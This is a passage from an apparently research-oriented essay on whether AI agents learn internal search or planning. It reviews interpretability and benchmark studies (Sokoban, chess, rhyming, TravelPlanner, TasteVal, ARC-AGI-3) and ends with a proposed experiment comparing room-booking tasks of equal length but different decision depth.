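In one task, models continued sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate the noun to get the article right. The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. In another task, a model read that there were five dogs and four had left. Models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained, but they still tended to write "there are 1 dog".

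Hanna and Ameisen found internal features that represented the planned word, such as "accountant", before the model wrote the article ("a" or "an"). Suppressing these features made the model worse at choosing "an". Strengthening them fivefold made models that had failed more likely to choose correctly, even those with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The planned word therefore affects which article the model writes. This ability grows with scale, but the plan extends only one word past the article.

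Planning further ahead would help in writing rhyming couplets, because a poet who has a rhyme in mind can build the whole line towards it. The largest model completed couplets with a correct rhyme about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't make it any easier to reach. These models mostly seem to carry the sound forward and use it when the line is about to end, which is closer to following a local rule than to planning the line.

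Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with earlier research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the planned rhyme did shape the rest of the line. Models with 14 billion parameters are small by current standards, so the trend with scale is more informative than the short range. None of this shows that the models compare alternatives, though, because the evidence in each case is about one intended word or sound.

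They also suggest why planning might be slow to appear. During pretraining, a model always receives the correct earlier words, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes, such as writing "a" before "accountant". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts does, and may be under more pressure to plan. They didn't test this.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, provide a partial test. They studied Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model on 12 tasks, after training the smaller model on those tasks by reinforcement learning. Both models wrote out their reasoning, and the researchers used probes to try to read the final answer at each point in it.

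In one task, the model had to say whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a list. When the smaller model had counted all but the last digit, the probe's accuracy was 51%, about the same as chance. It rose to 97% after the last digit. On commonsense questions, the probe could partly predict the answer much earlier, but it was less accurate than the model answering without any reasoning. Probes were also used to predict upcoming words. The correct word was among their top five predictions more than half the time for the next two words, and less often for later words.

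Reinforcement learning therefore improved the smaller model without noticeably moving the counting inside the network. This supports the written-search view and fits the shallow limits on planning in star graphs. But counting involves no choice between actions, so the task tests only one part of planning, whether a model has done the work in advance. The model may also have stored information in a form the probes couldn't read.

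The task strongly affects how far ahead a model represents its later choices. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers on different tasks and measured how much information the network's processing of the prompt contained about its later choices. This information fell to about a fifth of its starting level within ten tokens when the task was to continue sentences from an artificial grammar, but stayed high when the task was to find a path through a graph. On short paths, the prompt processing contained more information about the second node chosen than about the first, as if the network had worked backward from the goal.

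Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy. After a model had solved a puzzle, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how much its processing of the prompt had revealed about the correct path it didn't take. With standard training, it revealed 7.6 times as much about that path as about the decoy when paths had four nodes, and 1.45 times as much when they had six. The models had therefore kept some trace of an alternative. But these results are only correlations, so they don't show whether the alternative affected the choice or whether the network ever compared the two paths.

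### Foraging for thousands of steps

Sokoban and chess puzzles are deep but fairly short. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studied agents on a much longer task, ForageWorld. The agent lives in an arena of 96×96 squares but sees only the 9×11 area around it. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, often for thousands of steps. Food patches run out as the agent eats and refill slowly, and every episode takes place in a new arena. The agents had memory but no built-in model or planner.

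The agents explored in widening loops from the starting point, then began to travel directly between patches they had already found. They preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more food, and avoided those where they had met predators. A simple decoder given an agent's memory could predict better than chance where the agent would be 50 to 100 steps later. This is roughly the time between meals, since an agent ate about once every 95 steps.

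In a shorter article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call this a strong indicator of planning. They say that the task didn't require planning, so the agents seem to have adopted it because it was useful. They also point out that an agent walking towards food might only be deciding what to do from moment to moment.

The decoder can't rule that out, because an agent that remembers a patch and heads straight for it will be in a predictable place 50 steps later, even if it never considered going anywhere else. The decoder also did no better than chance unless training included an added reward for reporting the network's current position accurately. Agents trained without that reward did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. So the study shows that these networks can represent where they are going, but not that survival over thousands of steps led them to search.

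### Search has appeared in deep tasks

| Study | What the task demands | Strongest finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | Sokoban: lookahead to avoid dead ends | Steering, with examples of comparison |
| Jenner and colleagues | Chess puzzles: lookahead within one position | Steering |
| Cruz | Chess puzzles, including some with two good lines | Steering, with some evidence of comparison |
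| Sandmann and colleagues | Chess puzzles, mostly with sacrifices | Steering that late layers often overrule |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Choosing a word to fit a later one | Steering, mostly over very short distances |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Paths of four to six nodes | Representation, including of an unused path |
| Xu, Yu and colleagues | Written reasoning, often with many small steps | Representation, mostly short-range |
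| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Foraging for thousands of steps | Representation, with an added training objective |

In both games with signs of comparison, a good move can depend on what happens several moves later. The network trained on the longest task showed only representation. We would expect this pattern if decision depth, rather than length alone, selects for search.

The pattern is suggestive, but it could come partly from where researchers have looked. They chose Sokoban and chess because those games seem to need planning, and then ran their most thorough experiments on them. Nobody tested whether changing the foraging agents' represented destinations would make them walk somewhere else, so those agents might plan more than the evidence shows. The networks also differ in much more than task depth. The Sokoban agent's memory is laid out like its board, and Leela's network learned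 from the output of a search program.

The biggest gap in this evidence is that none of these studies examined a network trained on the kind of tasks that started the dispute, software projects or office work lasting hours, where an agent can write down its plans and test them as it goes. The language models they examined are also probably far smaller than today's leading agents. The Sokoban agent shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a planner inside a network, but there is almost no direct evidence about whether training on today's long agent tasks does so.

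## Which kinds of task would favour internal search if added to training

Companies can change how much an agent's training rewards lookahead by choosing which tasks to include. Five features of a task should matter most: dead ends that become apparent only later, a fixed budget shared across many choices, feedback that is slow or hard to get, an opponent who adapts, and rules that are new in every episode. In a task with any of these features, a step that looks good now may not work out later.

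Even then, the training may not reward *internal* search. An agent might instead learn to recognise a warning sign, test ideas in a simulator or write out its options. Internal search becomes likely only when these alternatives are missing, are unreliable or take too much time or compute.

### Dead ends that show only later

A local rule can correct a mistake after feedback reveals it, but only if the agent can still undo it. Suppose an agent is moving a company's sales records to a new database. At step 20 it checks that every customer's name and address have arrived, then deletes the old copy to free up space. Every later check passes until step 150, when the agent needs the dates of the sales for a tax report and finds that the new database never stored them.

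An agent trained on hundreds of such moves would probably learn to keep the old copy of the records until every program that reads it has run. It could also rehearse the move on a separate copy, or write a list of everything that uses the records.

But a rule of caution works only when the agent can avoid irreversible steps and still finish the task. If the disk can't hold both databases, the agent has to delete something, and what it can safely delete depends on what later jobs need. Training would therefore favour search more if every route to the goal included an irreversible step and which step was safe changed between episodes.

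Extra depth favours *internal* search only up to a point. As with Sokoban, a network that searches in a forward pass can do only a limited amount of computation per move, so the deepest tasks may lead agents to write or run a program instead.

### A fixed budget

Suppose an agent has a budget of 8 units. Option A uses 5 units and gains 6 points, while B and C each use 4 units and gain 4 points. An agent that picks the largest gain takes A, as does one that picks the largest gain per unit, because A gains 1.2 points per unit and the others gain 1. Both agents then have 3 units left, too few for B or C, and end with 6 points. An agent that looks ahead can see that B and C together use exactly 8 units and gain 8 points.

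Subtracting a price $\lambda$ for each unit spent does not fix the greedy score. A then scores $6-5\lambda$ and B scores $4-4\lambda$, so B beats A only if $\lambda$ is above 2, but B is worth buying only if $\lambda$ is below 1. The right choice depends on the whole set of options. The rule "leave enough for another purchase" works here, but it would fail if A gained 9, because A alone would then beat B and C together.

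If the agent can get refunds, it loses only time by trying A first. It buys A, finds that it can't use the other 3 units, returns A and buys B and C. But returning A drops its total gain from 6 to 0, so an agent that keeps only changes that immediately raise the total would stay at this local optimum, even though it could get a refund.

Restoring an agent from a saved checkpoint does not undo actions it has already committed, such as payments, and Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that the restored agent can repeat those actions.

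A budget rewards lookahead most when each purchase takes up a large share of it. If the options don't affect one another, picking those with the highest ratio of gain to cost falls short of the best total by at most the gain of the first option the agent can't afford. With hundreds of small purchases, that is a tiny share of the total. A long job with many small expenses may therefore reward lookahead less than a short job with three big ones.

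TravelPlanner is an existing test that includes a budget. An agent receives a request that sets the budget and may include preferences, uses six tools to look up information such as flights and accommodation, and writes an itinerary. It succeeds only if the itinerary meets every constraint and passes common-sense checks. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen models on this task. Their best model, with 7 billion parameters, succeeded on 62.8% of the test requests, up from 19.7% before reinforcement learning. Kimi K2.5, a leading open model without this training, scored below 15%.

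The trained model can evidently satisfy many constraints at once, but it may not need internal search to do so. The tools only look things up, so the agent spends nothing until it submits the itinerary. It also writes some reasoning before each tool call, where it could compare whole trips. It only has to stay within the budget, not find the best trip, so a rule like "take cheap flights and leave a margin" could help a lot. The test would reward lookahead more if each booking were final and better trips scored higher.

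### Slow or costly feedback

The agent that upgraded the payment library might have needed up to 200 trials. That's fine if a test takes a minute, but at one test a day the trials would take over six months. An agent that could predict which fixes would work would then have a big advantage.

Rules can still save many trials. If one of 64 changes caused a fault and a single test can check any group of them, the rule of repeatedly halving the group finds that change in six tests. Search helps more when the tests give different kinds of information and the best test depends on what the agent would do after each possible result.

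Laboratory work is a task of this kind. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from real records in drug discovery and genomics. An agent sees the records up to a decision and must choose the next step. Its choice is graded on 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

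The agents may have failed to look ahead, or may have lacked a biologist's rules about what to test first. Opus took a median of 35 minutes per task, compared with 5 for Astra, but its longer runs didn't give it an advantage. An agent would also have lost marks for choosing a good experiment that differed from the laboratory's.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments under a compute limit, using eight open-ended AI research tasks, each with a budget of 40 hours on one H100 AI chip. The model describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model then chooses the next one. Each model was compared with the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

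A model could achieve this by comparing possible series of experiments, or by knowing good recipes and so needing fewer experiments to find one that works. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 of the submitted solutions with the research literature. None had a newly invented component, and most of those from the more efficient runs combined known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute progress on these tasks mainly to "shallow and moderate optimization".

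Models are also getting better at predicting the results of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models' predictions with a guess that the next score would equal the last one. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the limit set by random noise. An accurate prediction can make an experiment unnecessary, but predicting a result isn't search.

Some of the planning on these tasks is visible in the text a model writes. The compute budget doesn't count this text, and Opus 5.0 became more efficient as it wrote more. In one version, it had to keep writing until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions and criteria for stopping an experiment early. It was 1.38 times as efficient in this version as at its usual maximum setting, although the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18)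 is consistent with no improvement.

TasteVal isn't a strong test of slow feedback, because scoring a solution typically takes less than 10 minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, and Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, though four tasks are too few for this drop to be statistically significant. In almost every run with the scoring method hidden, the models built their own test sets. So an agent that loses its feedback may make a substitute before it learns to look further ahead.

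The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. The models could learn the habit as a rule, and it helps throughout a 40-hour budget without requiring a plan for all 40 hours.

### An opponent who adapts

A local rule works only while similar situations keep rewarding the same action, and an opponent who notices the rule can change that. Suppose an agent buys parts from the same supplier every week. The supplier demands an extra 5 and threatens a delay that would cost the agent 8. Paying is cheaper this week, so the agent pays. The supplier learns that threats work and makes the same demand for 20 weeks, which costs the agent 100. If the supplier would have given up after one refusal, refusing would have cost only 8.

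Training with many such suppliers could teach the agent the rule "never pay after a threat". A supplier who discovers that rule may look for another weakness, such as a failure to check invoices. The agent could write out the supplier's likely responses before it answers, or practise against a model playing the supplier.

Acting at random can also protect an agent without any search. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability will break even on average against any opponent. But that includes an opponent who always plays rock, so training that rewards winning would still favour a strategy that beats such predictable opponents.

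The variety of opponents probably matters most. If every supplier in training adapts in the same way, their reactions are a regular part of the environment that rules can cover. Opponents who differ from one another and learn during the episode are harder to handle with rules. Leela's chess network doesn't show whether such opponents favour internal lookahead, because it learned from a search program and not from opponents who adapted to it.

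### Unfamiliar rules in every episode

When a task's rules change between episodes, an action that worked in one episode may fail in the next. Suppose an agent has to process refunds in a different company's in-house software every episode, and the button that saves a record in one program deletes it in another. The agent can still use general rules for exploring, such as trying each button on a test record and noting what changes. But it then has to use what it finds to choose a series of actions it has never practised.

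ARC-AGI-3 tests this with small games. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and the permitted actions, but no instructions or stated goal. The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people playing the game for the first time, so trial and error lowers it.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score as 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, and 99.9% in a set-up that also preserves its earlier reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with its earlier reasoning preserved, and that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3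 competition with 72.56%.

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, so it can't have relied mainly on trial and error. ARC Prize found that the model wrote the game's mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning actions, as the written-search view predicts. The large gap between the two set-ups also suggests that much of the useful work is in reasoning the model can return to. However, ARC Prize describes the preserved reasoning as opaque, so outsiders may not be able to read all of it.

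Other systems rely more on code. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this method and 13.33% without it.

The developer Jeremy Berman gave Claude Opus 5 a computer and didn't tell it to write simulators or search programs. According to 新智元's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), the model wrote 269 programs for the 25 public games, including search functions for 23 games and working simulators for 9. It finished 24 games in a single pass. Writing programs cost less than working through the games directly, because the model could reuse a function thousands of times.

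Berman's run is good evidence that a model will put its search into code when the task rewards search and a computer is available. A model might still search internally to decide which rule to test or which program to write, and neither this run nor a score of 100% rules that out.

Improving the procedure around a model may also help less with new rules than with familiar ones. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026) describes a study in which language models rewrote the software that controls an agent playing ARC-AGI-3. The changes helped on the games used to develop them. On other games, the average gain was 2.80 points, with a confidence interval of −1.44 to 7.35.

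| Task feature | Example | How an agent could manage without internal search | What would make internal search more useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead ends that show later | Moving sales records and deleting the old copy | Keep a backup or rehearse on a copy | Every route has an irreversible step, and the safe one varies |
| Fixed budget | Booking a trip | Compare whole trips in writing, or get refunds | A few large purchases that are final |
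| Slow or costly feedback | Choosing laboratory experiments | Build a quicker test or write out predictions | Tests whose usefulness depends on later choices |
| Opponent who adapts | Bargaining with a supplier | Act at random or practise against a simulated supplier | Varied opponents who learn during the episode |
| Unfamiliar rules | Using a new company's software | Write a simulator and search in it | No code, little text and a cost for each action |

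### How the training mix changes the answer

Adding a few deep tasks to a large amount of ordinary work could be enough to change how an agent behaves, provided that it sometimes succeeds on them. A small training set had a large effect in Wu and colleagues' travel experiments. A model with 3 billion parameters succeeded on 12.2% of requests before reinforcement learning, 37.5% after training on 100 requests, and 49.9% after training on 1,000. Doubling the number to 2,000 added less than one percentage point. The model had already learned from successful examples, so reinforcement learning had some existing ability to build on.

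The mix of difficulty also mattered. Wu and colleagues trained copies of the same model on 1,000 requests each.

| Training requests | Full success | Passed all common-sense checks | Met all the user's constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 45.3% | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Medium only | 41.1% | 69.2% | 49.0% |
| Hard only | 25.9% | 48.4% | 47.2% |
| Mixed (40% easy, 30% medium, 30% hard) | 49.9% | 83.0% | 51.0% |

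The model trained only on hard requests met the user's constraints about as often as the one trained on easy requests, but it was much worse at common sense. Wu and colleagues think it fully succeeded too rarely to learn the basics.

Their hard requests have more constraints, but these don't necessarily require the agent to look further ahead. The graph experiments described earlier are closer to the question, and there too a range of depths worked much better than deep examples alone. Adding very deep tasks to training may therefore not produce a planner unless the company also adds easier versions. Developers already have a reason to include these, because they make training more efficient.

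It's less clear whether an agent would use a planner learned on such tasks in its ordinary work. Wu and colleagues also tested their models on questions answerable by searching Wikipedia. Training on travel planning raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 30.7% to 35.0%. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 41.9% to 36.7% with the most detailed reward but rose to 42.9% with a less detailed one. *Planner-R1* (2025), another study that used reinforcement learning on TravelPlanner, found that its models mostly maintained or improved their performance on other tasks. The models did learn something useful for other tasks, but it may have been a habit of looking things up rather than a planner.

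An agent under pressure to be brief will tend to drop written planning when a rule is good enough. This pressure doesn't affect internal search, because a standard network runs all its layers on every forward pass. A network that learned to search on puzzles could therefore keep searching during routine bug fixes, even if this earned it no extra reward. But the search might activate only on inputs that resemble the puzzles, or other parts of the network might override it, as in the chess positions that called for a sacrifice.

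### Additions that would change little

Longer coding tasks with good tests would probably do little to favour internal search. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) describes 100 scientific coding tasks in which agents had up to 12 hours to improve a working program before a hidden test. Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 of them. Even over 12 hours, an agent that starts with a working program can often improve it one tested change at a time, as in the payments upgrade. Training on more tasks like these would mainly reward doing that reliably.

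Some programs would be exceptions, such as one that takes hours to test or one that needs a redesign.

Giving an agent 10,000 invoices instead of 100, or a longer chain of arithmetic problems, would also do little to favour internal search, because no choice would depend on what came later. More box puzzles wouldn't help either if they reused a few rooms that the network could memorise. Adding dead ends would have little effect if a warning appeared before each one.

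### Training on equal lengths and different depths

Researchers could test the effect of decision depth by training matched models on tasks that are equally long but need different amounts of lookahead. They could use a simple room-booking task. The agent sees a list of 45 teams, each of which accepts only certain rooms, and books a room for one team at a time. It can't change a booking later.

In the shallow version, the first team accepts either the Red room or the Blue room. A second team accepts Red or Green, and a third accepts only Blue. The first team should get Red, because the second can move to Green and the third has no alternative to Blue. The agent only has to check one other team for each room the first team accepts.

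In the deep version, a chain of seven teams depends on each room. If the first team takes Red, the next team in that chain has to take another room, which displaces the team after it, and so on until the last team takes a spare room. The Blue chain looks the same, but its last team has no spare room. The agent can't tell the two apart without following a chain to its end.

Each episode would contain three of these choices. The deep version needs 15 teams per choice, or 45 in total. The shallow version needs only three per choice, so it would include another 36 teams, with their own rooms, to reach the same total. In both versions, an agent that guesses at the three choices and gets everything else right would succeed one time in eight. The room names and the arrangement of teams would change in every episode to prevent memorisation.

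Both groups should start from copies of the same model. Networks rarely discover a deep strategy from deep examples alone, so the deep group should train on chains of one to seven teams, with extra teams to keep the total at 45. Researchers should also compare models that have reached the same success rate. Otherwise a difference inside the networks might only show that one group had learned its task better.

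Half the models in each group could write before each booking, and the other half would have to answer immediately. None could run code. Researchers could use probes at the moment of the first team's booking to check whether a network represents how each chain ends. If they altered its activations so that the Blue chain seemed to have the spare room instead of the Red one, a network that compares the chains should switch to Blue.

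With only two rooms, the agent can choose correctly by following one chain, so some episodes should offer the first team three or four rooms. The researchers should also test their methods on a network they have deliberately trained to search. If the probes miss the search there, failing to find search in the other networks would be only weak evidence that those networks don't use it.

Internal search should appear in both the shallow and deep groups if length alone selects for it, but mainly in the deep group if depth does. If the written-search view is right, deep models that can write should search internally less than those that have to answer immediately, though the models that can't write may fail on the longest chains. Another group could be trained to book rooms for 180 teams with only shallow choices. If these models searched internally more than the ones trained on 45 teams, that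 would be direct evidence that length has an effect.
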